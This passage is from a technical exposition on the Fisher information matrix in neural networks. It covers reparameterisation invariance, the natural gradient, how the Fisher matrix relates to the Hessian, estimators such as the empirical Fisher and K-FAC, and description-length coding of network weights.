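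For F⁻¹H, the two transformation rules combine to give

F′⁻¹H′ = (J F⁻¹ Jᵀ)(J⁻ᵀ H J⁻¹) = J (F⁻¹H) J⁻¹

At a minimum of the loss, a smooth, invertible reparameterisation can change the Hessian H and the Fisher information F, but it leaves the eigenvalues of F⁻¹H unchanged, and therefore also its trace and determinant. Suppose a coin landed heads in 90% of tosses, so that the loss is lowest at p = 0.9. At that point, H and F are both 11.1 when the parameter is the probability and both 0.09 when it is the logit, so their ratio is 1 in each case. Some invariant measures of sharpness use this ratio.

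The rank is less useful in practice than the table suggests. Computed eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero, so researchers count the eigenvalues above a threshold, and that count, unlike the rank, depends on the coordinates. If F has 1 and 0.001 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, one eigenvalue exceeds a threshold of 0.01. Expressing the second weight in units 100 times as large multiplies its entry by 10,000, to 10, so both eigenvalues exceed the threshold.

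*The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig, 2023) measures how much a change of units can affect the trace of the Hessian in a trained network. The paper compares an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 with SGD and with Adam. In the original coordinates, the trace was 1,532 for SGD and 1,930 for Adam, and SGD also had the smaller generalisation gap, 5.2 percentage points against 7.2. Rewriting the SGD solution in the coordinates ψ = θ/2 raised its trace to 6,144, while using ψ = 2θ lowered it to 384. Neither change altered the network or its generalisation gap.

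This reversal depends on describing the two solutions in different units. If both used ψ = θ/2, both traces would grow fourfold and SGD's would still be smaller. A change of coordinates that treats layers differently is more troublesome, because it can reverse the order even when applied to both solutions. Suppose one solution has a trace of 10 from its first layer and 1 from its second, and another has 1 and 9. The first solution looks sharper, with a total of 11 against 10. If the new coordinates double the first layer's weights, that layer's contributions fall to a quarter, and the second solution looks sharper, with 9.25 against 3.5.

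### The natural gradient

These facts were first used in machine learning to improve training. Gradient descent changes the weights by dθ = −η∇L, where η is the step size. Applying the same rule in ψ gives the step −ηJ⁻ᵀ∇L, whereas the original step, expressed in ψ, is −ηJ∇L. The two agree only if J is a rotation or reflection, so ordinary gradient descent follows different paths in different coordinates.

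The Japanese mathematician Shun-ichi Amari proposed multiplying the gradient by F⁻¹:

dθ = −η F⁻¹∇L

In ψ, the natural gradient step −ηF⁻¹∇L becomes −η(J F⁻¹ Jᵀ)(J⁻ᵀ∇L) = −ηJF⁻¹∇L, which is the original step mapped into ψ by J. Amari argued in *Neural Learning in Structured Parameter Spaces* (1996) that the natural gradient gives the true direction of steepest descent. The steepest direction is the one that lowers the loss most among small steps of equal length, so it depends on how length is measured. If squared length is the sum of squared changes in the weights, the steepest direction is −∇L. If it is dθᵀF dθ, the steepest direction is −F⁻¹∇L, which lowers the loss most for a given small change in the predictions.

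The coin with 90% heads shows the difference when we take one step from p = 0.5 with each method, using either the probability or the logit as the parameter.

| Method and step size | p after a step in the probability | p after a step in the logit |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, 0.1 | 0.660 | 0.510 |
| Natural gradient, 0.1 | 0.540 | 0.540 |
| Natural gradient, 1 | 0.900 | 0.832 |

With a step size of 0.1, the natural gradient gives the coin almost the same bias in both coordinates. With a step size of 1, one step reaches the minimum in the probability but falls short of it in the logit. The formula gives the right direction and speed at the starting point, but a straight line in one coordinate is a curve in the other, so a long step ends in a different place. Martens shows that the discrepancy depends on the step size and on how strongly φ bends. It is zero when φ is affine.

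A natural gradient step of finite size can give different results under different parameterisations, and practitioners usually set the step size close to 1, as *Accelerating Natural Gradient with Higher-Order Invariance* (2018) points out. The paper corrects each step for the curvature of the space, which makes the discrepancy shrink faster as steps get smaller. One version of the correction takes about as long to compute as the original method, and the corrected methods converged faster in experiments.

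In *Natural Gradient Works Efficiently in Learning* (1998), Amari proved that learning with the natural gradient, using examples one at a time, eventually estimates the parameters as accurately as the best method that uses all the examples together. He also suggested that it might shorten or remove plateaus, the long stretches of training in which the loss barely falls.

When F is singular, many steps solve the natural gradient equation, and a common theoretical remedy is to use the pseudoinverse, which picks the shortest one. Which step is shortest depends on the coordinates, but all of them change the predictions in the same way to first order. *Invariance Properties of the Natural Gradient in Overparametrised Systems* (2022) proves that the resulting change in the model is the same in every parameterisation, but only for infinitesimal steps.

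### Carrying a metric along

Kristiadi and colleagues dispute that invariance is a reason to choose F. A metric assigns a length to a small step, and any metric can be written as a matrix G. Ordinary length corresponds to the identity matrix, I. The trace of H is the trace of G⁻¹H with G = I, and the gradient descent step is −ηG⁻¹∇L with G = I. In both cases the metric doesn't appear in the usual formula because multiplying by I changes nothing.

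A metric that is the identity in the old coordinates becomes J⁻ᵀJ⁻¹ in the new ones, by the same rule that F follows. Kristiadi and colleagues argue that the apparent failures of invariance come from replacing this transformed metric with a new identity matrix. Their simplest example is the loss Σθᵢ² with ψ = 3θ. The Hessian H is 2I in the old coordinates and (2/9)I in the new ones, while the metric changes from I to (1/9)I, so G⁻¹H is 2I in both. At a minimum of the loss, the eigenvalues, trace and determinant of G⁻¹H are invariant for any metric G. Gradient descent with infinitesimal steps also follows the same path in all coordinates if the metric is transformed with them.

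The mathematics is correct, but this kind of invariance comes from keeping track of the original coordinates. A second researcher who started in ψ and used the identity metric there would get different numbers, and could carry that metric consistently into θ. The rule ensures that each researcher's result stays the same when the coordinates change, but it does not determine which metric to use. Kristiadi and colleagues accept this and present it as an advantage, since researchers can choose a metric for reasons other than invariance.

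The same applies to F itself. Its trace is the trace of G⁻¹F with G = I, so it compares the metric given by the predictions with ordinary length in weight space. Anyone reporting the trace also needs to state where the identity came from, because the trace's definition depends on it.

Someone who computes F from scratch in the new coordinates with standard differentiation software gets J⁻ᵀFJ⁻¹, even if they don't know about the old coordinates. Researchers who start in θ and those who start in ψ therefore agree on the length of every step if they measure it with F, but generally not if they each use the identity.

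Kristiadi and colleagues note that other matrices share this property. Martens gives a general form, the average of KᵀAK, where K is the Jacobian of the network's outputs with respect to the weights and A is a matrix that doesn't depend on the parameterisation. The empirical Fisher, which uses the training labels, has this form. So does the matrix with A = I, which measures the squared change in the logits.

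Common approximations to F often don't transform correctly under reparameterisation. Researchers who can't store the whole matrix may keep only its diagonal, which transforms correctly only when φ acts on each weight separately. Damping, which adds a small multiple of the identity to make F invertible, makes the result depend on the original coordinates again.

The effect of damping can be large. In *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, Picozzi (2026) applied the damped natural gradient to the activations (the numbers passed between layers) of a language model with 410 million parameters, and changed their coordinates in ways that left the model's output unchanged. When the damping matrix followed the transformation rule, the direction of the step agreed with the original to within one part in a trillion. When Picozzi used a fresh identity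 matrix in each coordinate system, the median error was 1.23 times the length of the correct step.

### Relabelling a point and moving to another

Kristiadi and colleagues distinguish reparameterisation from the rescaling symmetry between two layers of a ReLU network, although the two look similar. Reparameterisation describes the same network in a different coordinate system, which changes the network's coordinates, whereas rescaling moves to a different point, in the same coordinate system, that computes the same function.

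The two-weight network f(x) = abx shows why they are easy to confuse. At (1, 1) every entry of F is 1. Introduce the new coordinates a′ = 10a and b′ = b/10. The Jacobian has 10 and 0.1 on its diagonal, so the rule gives

F′ = [ 0.01 1 ; 1 100 ]

with a nonzero eigenvalue of 100.01. Now keep the original coordinates and move to the point (10, 0.1). F there is the same matrix, because the function is a′b′x in the new coordinates and has the same form as before. The numbers coincide, though in the first case the weights haven't moved.

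Transforming the metric along with the coordinates helps with a relabelling, but not with a move to a different point that computes the same function. Under a relabelling, the metric for ordinary length in the old coordinates becomes J⁻ᵀJ⁻¹ in the new ones, and the trace of G⁻¹H stays at 2. A move from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) doesn't change the coordinates, so the metric is the identity at both points, and the trace of G⁻¹H is 2 at the first and 100.01 at the second. Each value is invariant under reparameterisation, but the two differ even though the networks compute the same function. The argument of Kristiadi and colleagues therefore doesn't answer the rescaling objection of Dinh and colleagues, and Kristiadi and colleagues say that their analysis doesn't cover symmetries.

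A metric answers the objection only if it assigns equal lengths to steps at the two points that correspond under the symmetry. F does, because corresponding steps change the predictions equally. At (1, 1), increasing a by 0.01 raises the output coefficient ab by 0.01. The corresponding step at (10, 0.1) increases a by 0.1 and also raises ab by 0.01. Both steps have Fisher length 0.01, but the second has ten times the ordinary length of the first.

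The predictions never change along the curve ab = 1, so its Fisher length between the two points is zero, and the rescaled networks are the same point under the Fisher metric. But the same symmetry makes F singular, so F⁻¹H doesn't exist and the invariant ratio from the table can't be used for this network, even though the symmetry is a reason to want it.

### Chentsov's theorem

The strongest case for F comes from a theorem by Nikolai Chentsov, which concerns changes to the data, not to the parameters. A statistic is any function of the data, such as the number of heads in 100 tosses. It is sufficient if, once we know its value, the rest of the data adds no information about the parameter. The number of heads is sufficient because, once we know it, the order of the tosses doesn't depend on p. The whole sequence and the count therefore have the same Fisher information, 100/(p(1 − p)).

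Chentsov proved that, up to a constant factor, the Fisher metric is the only metric on models with finitely many outcomes that stays the same under every sufficient statistic. Dowty (2017), in *Chentsov's theorem for exponential families*, says this makes the Fisher metric effectively the only natural metric on a statistical model.

Other metrics can depend on details of the outcomes that carry no information about the parameter. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability p, and whenever it does, a machine lights a red or a blue lamp with equal odds. The outcomes are now heads with red, heads with blue, and tails, with probabilities p/2, p/2 and 1 − p. The colour carries no information about p, so a sensible distance between coins should ignore it. If p changes by dp, the squared changes in the probabilities add up to 2dp² without the lamp and 1.5dp² with it. The Fisher metric divides each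 squared change by the probability of its outcome before adding them up, and gives dp²/(p(1 − p)) in both cases.

The sum of squared changes is a valid metric, and it transforms correctly when we describe the coin by its logit instead of its probability. It fails only when the description of the outcomes changes. Picozzi makes the same distinction, noting that every metric transforms consistently between coordinates, while Chentsov's condition on the data singles out the Fisher metric. Zhao and colleagues mention both properties in a single sentence, which makes them easy to confuse.

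"Information" is a reasonable name because random processing of the data can't increase the Fisher metric. For example, if someone records each toss of a fair coin wrongly 10% of the time, the Fisher information about p, the probability of heads, falls from 4 to 2.56 per toss. *Information geometry and sufficient statistics* (2012) proves this property and shows that it determines the metric up to a constant factor.

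Mathematicians have since extended Chentsov's theorem beyond finite sets of outcomes. Dowty used the central limit theorem to prove a version for exponential families, a class that includes the normal, binomial and Poisson distributions. This version requires the metric to grow by a factor of n when the data consist of n independent observations.

For a neural network, the theorem justifies measuring changes in the predicted distribution with the Fisher metric and rules out alternatives such as the squared change in the logits. It does not specify which inputs to average over, and F can differ between training and test images. It also gives no reason to favour the trace or eigenvalues of F, which also depend on how we measure length in weight space.

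## How the Fisher matrix relates to the curvature of the loss

At a minimum of the loss, the Fisher matrix F and the Hessian H change in the same way when the coordinates change, and many researchers treat them as the same matrix. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025), for example, argues that the two coincide at any minimum of a classifier's loss, so one can estimate the Hessian's eigenvalues from F. But they coincide only under conditions that many trained networks don't meet.

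### Splitting the Hessian in two

The loss depends on the weights only through the logits. Write ℓ for the loss on one training example and J for the Jacobian of the logits with respect to the weights, as in the formula F = average of Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J. The slope of ℓ along a weight is a sum over the logits zₖ, in which each term multiplies ∂ℓ/∂zₖ by the rate at which the weight moves zₖ. Differentiating these products again gives two terms:

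H = average over examples of [ Jᵀ(∇²ℓ)J + Σₖ (∂ℓ/∂zₖ) ∇²zₖ ]

Here ∇²ℓ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the logits, and ∇²zₖ is the matrix of second derivatives of logit k with respect to the weights. The average of Jᵀ(∇²ℓ)J is the generalised Gauss–Newton matrix.

For softmax with cross-entropy, ℓ = −z_y + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), where y is the correct class. The label appears only in −z_y, which is linear and has no second derivative. So ∇²ℓ doesn't depend on the label. It equals diag(p) − ppᵀ, which makes the Gauss–Newton matrix equal to F. The slope ∂ℓ/∂zₖ is pₖ − yₖ, where yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Therefore

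H = F + R, with R = average over examples of Σₖ (pₖ − yₖ) ∇²zₖ

The residual R multiplies the curvature of each logit by the error in its predicted probability. With squared-error loss, the formula is the same except that the error is the output minus the target.

F is never negative in any direction, because vᵀFv is the average of (g·v)², where g is the score. R has no such restriction. In the two-weight network f(x) = abx with target x, the split is

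H = [ b² ab ; ab a² ] + (ab − 1) [ 0 1 ; 1 0 ]

At a = b = 0 the first matrix, F, is zero, and H has eigenvalues 1 and −1. The loss falls if a and b move away from zero with the same sign and rises if they move with opposite signs. F captures neither change because a small step away from (0, 0) leaves the output at zero to first order.

In this network, and in larger ReLU networks without normalisation layers, R has zeros on its diagonal. Away from the ReLU kinks, each logit is linear in the weights of any one layer when the other layers are fixed. As Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) point out in *Better Hessians Matter*, H and F therefore agree on every block that pairs weights from the same layer, and R can be nonzero only for pairs of weights from different layers. The same-layer blocks include the diagonal, so H and F have the same trace throughout training, however bad the fit,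 though their eigenvalues can still differ.

### Does a good fit make H close to F?

H and F can differ even at a minimum of the loss. For a model with one weight w, output w² and target −1, the loss ½(w² + 1)² has its minimum at w = 0, where H is 2 and F is 0. At a minimum, the errors multiplied by the slopes of the outputs average to zero, but R contains the errors multiplied by the second derivatives of the outputs, and their average need not be zero.

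R is small if every error is small or if the errors cancel. Given enough data, they cancel if the model's probabilities match the true frequencies of the labels. For example, among inputs that get a probability of 0.9 for some class, the error is −0.1 nine times out of ten and 0.9 the tenth time. Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026) object in *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature* that training labels are fixed, so matching them exactly requires a probability of 1 for every correct label, which a softmax classifier reaches only with infinite weights. Their objection rules out H being exactly equal to F on a training set, but the two could still be close.

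With squared loss, R goes to zero as the network approaches a perfect fit, while F, the average of JᵀJ, generally doesn't, so F approximates H increasingly well. At a perfect fit F equals H, so the invariant ratio F⁻¹H, where it exists, is the identity matrix for every network, whether its minimum is flat or sharp.

With cross-entropy, F vanishes too. Take a binary classifier with label 1, a single weight w, logit z(w) and p = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). The loss −log p has slope −(1 − p)z′, and differentiating again gives

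H = p(1 − p)z′² − (1 − p)z″

The first term is F and the second is R. Both contain the factor 1 − p, which cancels in their ratio, so |R/F| = |z″|/(p z′²). F therefore approximates H well when the second derivative of the logit z is small compared with p z′², which a small loss does not guarantee. For example, if z = log w, H/F approaches 2 as w grows and the loss goes to zero.

In real networks the logits usually grow along with the weights, which shrinks the relative difference between the Fisher matrix and the Hessian, but slowly. Suppose the two-weight network classifies the input x = 1, with logit z = ab and label 1, and a stays equal to b. Both matrices then have eigenvectors along (1, 1), a direction that changes the logit, and (1, −1), which doesn't change it to first order.

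| p | Loss (nats) | F along (1, 1) | H along (1, 1) | F along (1, −1) | H along (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.396 | 0.296 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.0910 | 0.0810 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 0.00184 | 0.00174 | 0 | 0.0001 |

The loss falls by a factor of a thousand, while the gap between the Fisher matrix F and the Hessian H along the direction (1, 1) only falls from 25% of F to 5%. Along (1, −1), H stays nonzero even though F is always zero.

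Tang, Chen and Liu (2026) prove the general version in *Beyond Quadratic Loss*. If the probabilities of all correct labels approach 1 and the derivatives of the logits stay bounded, the whole Hessian goes to zero, so a network can look flat simply because it is confident.

Both matrices also describe a smaller neighbourhood as the model becomes more confident. Suppose the model gives a wrong class a tiny probability ε, and a step multiplies the odds of that class by exp(u). While the new probability is small, the KL divergence is about ε(exp(u) − 1 − u), and the Fisher approximation is ½εu². These are 0.72ε and 0.5ε for u = 1, but 142ε and 12.5ε for u = 5. Tang and colleagues found the corresponding shape in the loss of six small networks, with a narrow quadratic core surrounded by a steep wall. Just before training became unstable, a typical optimiser step was about as long as the core was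 wide.

### Comparisons in trained networks

Measurements suggest that F approximates the largest curvatures of H well late in training, but the small and negative ones poorly. Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) made the most detailed comparison in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*. They trained language models with 150 million parameters on 3 billion tokens and estimated the eigenvalues of both matrices with the Lanczos method, which needs only matrix-vector products. With 1,200 of these products, they could resolve eigenvalues about a million times smaller than the largest.

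The largest eigenvalues of the Fisher matrix F and the Hessian H of the loss agreed at every batch size. The smaller eigenvalues fell as a power of their rank by size, with exponents of about 0.96 for F and 0.65 for H, so a tenfold increase in rank divides the eigenvalues of F by about 9 and those of H by only about 4.5. H also had negative eigenvalues.

These models had a loss of around 2.5 nats per token, which is far from a perfect fit, because the next word of a text can't be predicted with certainty. So any agreement between the Fisher matrix F and the Hessian H must come mostly from errors cancelling.

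Meterez and colleagues also tested whether F can predict training. They replaced the loss with a quadratic function whose curvature is F and continued training on it. When they did this 90% of the way through the original run, the quadratic predicted the fall in the true loss to within 10% for at least another 8% of the run. When they did it 10% of the way through, the prediction failed almost immediately.

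Hong and colleagues compared F and H through influence scores, which estimate how a model's predictions would change if it were retrained without some of its training examples. The scores require the inverse of H. They computed the scores for small tanh networks trained on 1,617 images of digits, first with the exact H and then with a series of matrices that take less computation, ending in K-FAC (described below). They checked each set of scores against actual retraining. In an eight-layer network, replacing H with F accounted for 72% of the total loss of accuracy in the scores after 10 epochs, 19% after 100 and 5% after 1,000, by which point F was a good substitute for H. The networks were tiny, so the percentages may not carry over to large ones.

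Negative curvature also appears in a much larger model. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, estimated the spectrum of H for OpenAI's open-weight 120-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia text and found very large negative eigenvalues. F can't have negative eigenvalues, so the two matrices must differ substantially in those directions. But the estimate used only ten Lanczos steps, and the model may never have been trained to a minimum on that text.

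### The empirical Fisher

The empirical Fisher, C, uses the training labels, whereas F uses labels drawn from the model. For networks with smooth activation functions, averaging −∇² log p over the model's own labels also gives F, as the derivation from the KL divergence showed. The table compares C with F and H.

| Quantity averaged | Labels drawn from the model | Training labels |
|---|---|---|
| g gᵀ | F | C |
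| −∇² log p | F | H |

With the model's labels, the two averages must be equal. With the training labels, nothing forces them to be.

A single logit with p = 0.9 for label 1 has F = 0.09. An example whose training label is 1 contributes (1 − p)² = 0.01 to C, and one whose label is 0 contributes p² = 0.81. If nine in ten such examples have label 1, the average is 0.09 and C equals F. If the network has fitted a training set in which all of them have label 1, C is 0.01, a ninth of F. At p = 0.99, C would be 1/99 of F.

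Kunstner and colleagues warn that C, despite its name, is not an estimate of F from samples and generally gives no reliable information about curvature. In least squares, their simplest case, F is the average of JᵀJ and C is the average of r²JᵀJ, where r is the error on each example. If every error is 0.1, C is a hundredth of F. As the fit becomes perfect, C goes to zero while F approaches H. Every network that fits its training data perfectly will therefore appear flat if sharpness is measured with C.

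C approaches F at the minimum if the model can represent the true distribution of the labels and there is enough data to find it. High accuracy doesn't guarantee this. When Kunstner and colleagues fitted logistic regression to data that violated its assumptions, C was far from F at the minimum even though the classifier was at least 85% accurate. When the assumptions held, C was a good approximation to F, and accuracy was 73%.

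C is a Gauss–Newton matrix if one splits the loss at the probability of the correct label instead of at the logits, and this is a common defence of using C. But the slope of −log p with respect to p is −1/p, which is never zero, so the part of the Hessian that this split discards doesn't vanish at a perfect fit. Kunstner and colleagues conclude that this split removes the reason for using a Gauss–Newton matrix.

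C measures noise. At a minimum, where the average gradient is zero, C is the covariance of the gradients of single examples, and dividing it by the batch size gives the covariance of the gradient noise in SGD. Thomas, Pedregosa and colleagues (2019), in *On the interplay between noise and curvature*, attribute some of the flaws in earlier work to confusion between F, H and this covariance. Rescaling the loss distinguishes noise from curvature, because doubling the loss doubles H but quadruples C.

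Noise and curvature are still related. Zhang, Yang and Tu compared the diagonal entries of the noise covariance and H, layer by layer, and found that the noise grows as a power of the curvature, with an exponent between 1 and 2. The exponent was about 1 for squared error and higher for cross-entropy. The directions of the leading eigenvectors match better than the sizes. In *Rethinking Bregman Divergences in Kronecker-Factored Optimizers* (2026), the five leading eigenvectors of the gradient covariance and of H in the attention layers of a small transformer overlapped by 0.75 to 0.90, where 1 is complete agreement. For the 180th to 200th eigenvectors, the overlap was about 0.1.

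### Estimating F

F is usually too large to store, and with many classes even averaging over the labels takes a lot of computation. The usual remedy is to draw labels from the model and average g gᵀ over the draws. As Kunstner and colleagues point out, this takes no more computation than C, because each draw needs one ordinary backward pass.

Estimating F from sampled labels is noisy. For a single logit with p = 0.9, a draw gives 0.01 with probability 0.9 and 0.81 with probability 0.1. The mean is 0.09, which equals F, but the standard deviation is 0.24. Getting the standard error down to 10% of F takes about 700 draws at p = 0.9 and about 9,700 at p = 0.99, so confident networks need the most draws. Averaging over many inputs reduces the noise, so one draw per input can be enough to estimate the trace over a large dataset, though single entries remain very uncertain.

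Soen and Sun derived the variance in closed form for networks of any depth, both for this gradient estimate and for the alternative of averaging −∇² log p over the draws. Both are right on average if the activation functions are smooth, and both variances shrink in proportion to the number of draws. For one weight w and one logit, the variances per draw are

- p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)² z′⁴ for the gradient estimate
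- p(1 − p) z″² for the second-derivative estimate

The second-derivative estimate is exact for weights in the last layer, because the logits are linear in those weights, so z″ is zero. However, second derivatives take much more computation, and the estimate can give negative values, which never occur on the diagonal of F.

Large networks have too many weights to compute the variance of every entry of the estimated matrix. Soen and Sun (2024), in *Trade-Offs of Diagonal Fisher Information Matrix Estimators*, therefore studied the diagonal, which has only one entry per weight, and derived bounds on each entry's variance that can be computed by automatic differentiation. Neither estimate is always better, because the gradient estimate is noisy where small changes in a weight change the output a lot, while the second-derivative estimate is noisy where the output is strongly curved in that weight.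 In a toy regression problem, the noise of the gradient estimate was enough to make natural gradient descent unstable.

Even an exact diagonal omits interactions between weights. In the two-weight network at (1, 1), every entry of F is 1. A small step that raises a and lowers b by the same amount has Fisher length zero, because the product ab doesn't change to first order. Using only the diagonal amounts to assuming the two changes are independent, which gives the step a positive length.

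Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC), which James Martens and Roger Grosse introduced in 2015 to speed up training, keeps some of the interactions between weights. In a fully connected layer, the gradient for the weight from input i to unit j is aᵢsⱼ, where aᵢ is the activation of the input and sⱼ is the slope of log p with respect to the unit's total input. An entry of F for two weights in the layer is the average of aᵢaₖsⱼsₗ. K-FAC replaces this average with the average of aᵢaₖ times the average of sⱼsₗ. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units, this reduces a trillion entries to two million, and inverting the approximation requires inverting only two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices.

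The replacement is exact if activations and slopes are independent, but they often aren't. Suppose a² is 2 and s² is 0 on half the inputs, and the reverse on the other half. The true entry, the average of a²s², is 0, while K-FAC gives 1. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, K-FAC's wrong eigenvalues caused the largest share of the error in most settings. A variant, EK-FAC, removes that share by keeping K-FAC's eigenvectors and re-estimating the size of F along each one from the gradients.

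K-FAC also usually ignores interactions between layers. Granziol and Juarev tested the same simplification on H in a language model with 600 million parameters. They multiplied random vectors by the full matrix and by only its within-layer blocks. The difference between the two products was 94% as long as the full-matrix product. Their test was on H, so it doesn't show how much of the missing part belongs to F and how much to R.

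### A few large eigenvalues and many near zero

Most eigenvalues of F in a neural network are close to zero and a few are much larger, according to *A Teacher-Student Perspective on the Dynamics of Learning Near the Optimal Point* (2025). That paper summarises a line of work that includes *Universal statistics of Fisher information in deep neural networks* (2019), in which Karakida, Akaho and Amari analysed wide networks with random weights.

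For a network with one output and squared error, the nonzero eigenvalues of F on N inputs are those of an N × N matrix whose entries are the dot products between the output's gradients at each pair of inputs, divided by N. In a wide random network these dot products hardly vary. If they are 1 for an input with itself and 0.5 for two different inputs, then with 1,000 inputs F has one eigenvalue of 0.5005 and 999 of 0.0005. If the network has a million weights, the other 999,000 are zero. The large eigenvalue exists because the gradients at different inputs have a large part in common, so moving the weights along its eigenvector changes the outputs for all inputs together.

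Training changes the gradients, but the spectrum of F remains uneven. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *A Reparametrization-Invariant Sharpness Measure Based on Information Geometry*, trained a network with 5,393 weights to separate three clusters of points in the plane. A few eigenvalues of F were much larger than the rest, which were almost zero. A step of length 0.5 along either of the first two eigenvectors visibly moved the boundaries between the classes, but a step of the same length along the tenth hardly moved them.

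In trained classifiers, the number of large eigenvalues is usually about the number of classes. Jang and colleagues attribute this to inputs from the same class having similar logit gradients after training, so that each class contributes roughly one strong direction, which separates it from the others. In the language models of Meterez and colleagues, the classes are the 8,192 vocabulary tokens. In the runs with batches of 1 and 64 sequences, the spectrum broke at around the 8,192nd eigenvalue, and the eigenvectors above the break lay mostly in the last layer, which produces the logits.

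The sizes of these eigenvalues depend on the coordinates. Adam, for example, divides each weight's step by a running estimate of that weight's typical gradient size, which amounts to giving every weight its own unit. Meterez and colleagues computed the spectrum of F in both the original units and Adam's. For the model trained with batches of 1,024, the separate group of large eigenvalues in the last layer disappeared in Adam's units. The long tail of small eigenvalues had the same exponent in both.

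## Information in the weights as a coding length

Fisher information measures how much data reveal about a parameter, while information in the weights is what the weights store about the data. The two are connected by how precisely the data determine each weight. By the Cramér–Rao bound, N examples can determine a weight with Fisher information F per example to within about 1/√(NF). The examples do not determine finer digits, so the weight can be stored without them. If the weight could have been anywhere in a range of width R, there are about R√(NF) distinguishable values, and specifying one takes log(R√(NF)) nats. With R = 2 and N = 100, that is 3.0 nats if F is 1 and 5.3 nats if F is 100.

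F supplies the precision in this estimate but not the range. Most of the difficulties with the idea come from the range.

### Sending noisy weights

In 1993 Hinton and van Camp, in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, proposed training networks to keep the information in their weights small. They imagined a sender who knows the inputs and the correct outputs, and a receiver who knows only the inputs. The sender trains a network, then sends its weights followed by its errors, so that the receiver can reconstruct the outputs exactly. More precise weights lengthen the first part of the message and shorten the second, and the best network is the one with the shortest total.

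If the sender rounds every weight to the same fine tolerance and uses a code based on a normal distribution centred on zero, the length of the message describing the weights is a constant plus a multiple of the sum of the squared weights. Minimising the total message length is then ordinary training with weight decay. Hinton and van Camp considered this code wasteful, because a network can often tolerate large errors in some of its weights. They replaced each weight with a normal distribution Q that has its own mean and variance, and asked how many bits it takes to send a weight with that much noise.

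Suppose a weight has the value 0.5 and can tolerate noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Let Q be the normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation. The sender and receiver agree in advance on a code based on P, a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The sender draws a value from Q, rounds it to the nearest thousandth and sends it, which takes 11.5 bits on average. Drawing the value uses 8.7 random bits on average, which can come from another message. The receiver works out the correct outputs from the weights and the network's errors, reruns the training to recover Q, and then works out which random bits the sender used. This gives the receiver 8.7 bits of the other message, so the weight itself takes only 2.8 bits. Rounding to the nearest millionth would add about 10 bits to both the 11.5 and the 8.7, leaving the difference at 2.8.

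In general the net cost is KL(Q ‖ P). For a normal Q with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and a normal P with mean 0 and standard deviation λ, it is

KL(Q ‖ P) = log(λ/σ) + (σ² + μ²)/(2λ²) − ½

Doubling the noise saves almost one bit when σ is much smaller than λ. The box code of Hochreiter and Schmidhuber had the same property. *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding* (Honkela and Valpola, 2004) traces the refund argument to Wallace in 1990.

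Hinton and van Camp tested the method on a task with very little data, predicting the effectiveness of peptide molecules from 128 numbers each. They had 105 training cases and 420 test cases, and their network had 521 weights. They measured squared error on the test cases as a fraction of the error from always guessing the mean. The network scored 0.967 without any penalty, 0.317 with carefully tuned weight decay, and 0.286 with noisy weights.

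To get that result, they had to phase in the coding length of the weights, from 5% of its value to all of it. When they counted the full length from the start, training quickly made all the weights except the output bias equal and negative, so the network predicted the mean every time. This useless network had the lowest total description length of any they found, which they called a "serious embarrassment" for the principle or for their way of coding the weights. They also fitted P to the weights during training and didn't count the bits needed to send it, so the code was not fixed in advance.

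### Making the exchange rate adjustable

Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, and later Achille and colleagues took up the idea for deep networks. Their definition starts from a quantity with two parts:

C = (average of L(θ) over θ drawn from Q) + β KL(Q ‖ P)

L is the training loss, P is a distribution over the weights chosen before seeing the data, and Q is one chosen afterwards. The information in the weights at level β is KL(Q ‖ P) for the Q that minimises C = E_Q[L] + β KL(Q ‖ P), where β converts nats into units of loss. When β is high, this Q specifies the weights only coarsely. As β falls, it specifies them in finer detail, so the definition gives a curve over β instead of a single number.

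Achille and colleagues define L as a sum over the N training examples, so C is the length of Hinton and van Camp's message when β = 1. Elsewhere in these sections, L is the average loss, and the corresponding value is β = 1/N.

A trained network has one definite setting of its weights. The noise in Q is hypothetical and serves to measure the information in those weights. Achille and colleagues therefore call P and Q the pre-distribution and post-distribution instead of using the Bayesian terms "prior" and "posterior". In their lecture slides *The Emergence Theory of Representation Learning* (2019), Soatto and Achille compare the procedure to estimating the information in English by corrupting letters and checking how well people can restore the text. They attribute that experiment to Shannon, although his 1951 paper describes having people predict the next letter.

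The total message length is not very informative for a real network. Sending the labels of 60,000 images in ten classes directly takes at most about 138,000 nats, and encoding a network with millions of weights usually takes far more. Achille and colleagues conclude that the useful quantity is how the code length changes with β.

Achille and Soatto tested whether such a code length behaves like information by training image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with random labels, which can only be memorised. Memorising one of ten equally likely labels lowers the summed loss by up to log 10 = 2.30 nats. It also requires storing at least 2.30 nats, which adds at least 2.30β to the training objective. Memorising should therefore lower the objective only if β is below 1. Networks of several designs did switch sharply from fitting the random labels to ignoring them near β = 1. With real labels, the network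 learned the task without overfitting over a wide range of β above 1. The information needed to fit the labels rose as they became more random. For completely random labels the increase was about 3 nats per image, somewhat more than the minimum of 2.30.

### The Gaussian case

The Fisher matrix enters when P and Q are both normal distributions. Let P have mean zero and covariance λ²I, and let Q be centred on the trained weights θ*, with covariance Σ to be chosen. For k weights,

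KL(Q ‖ P) = ½ [ ‖θ*‖²/λ² + tr(Σ)/λ² + k log λ² − log det Σ − k ]

If θ* is a minimum and the noise is small, the noise raises the expected loss by ½ tr(HΣ). Differentiating C with respect to Σ and setting the result to zero gives

½H + (β/2λ²) I − (β/2) Σ⁻¹ = 0, so Σ = β (H + (β/λ²) I)⁻¹

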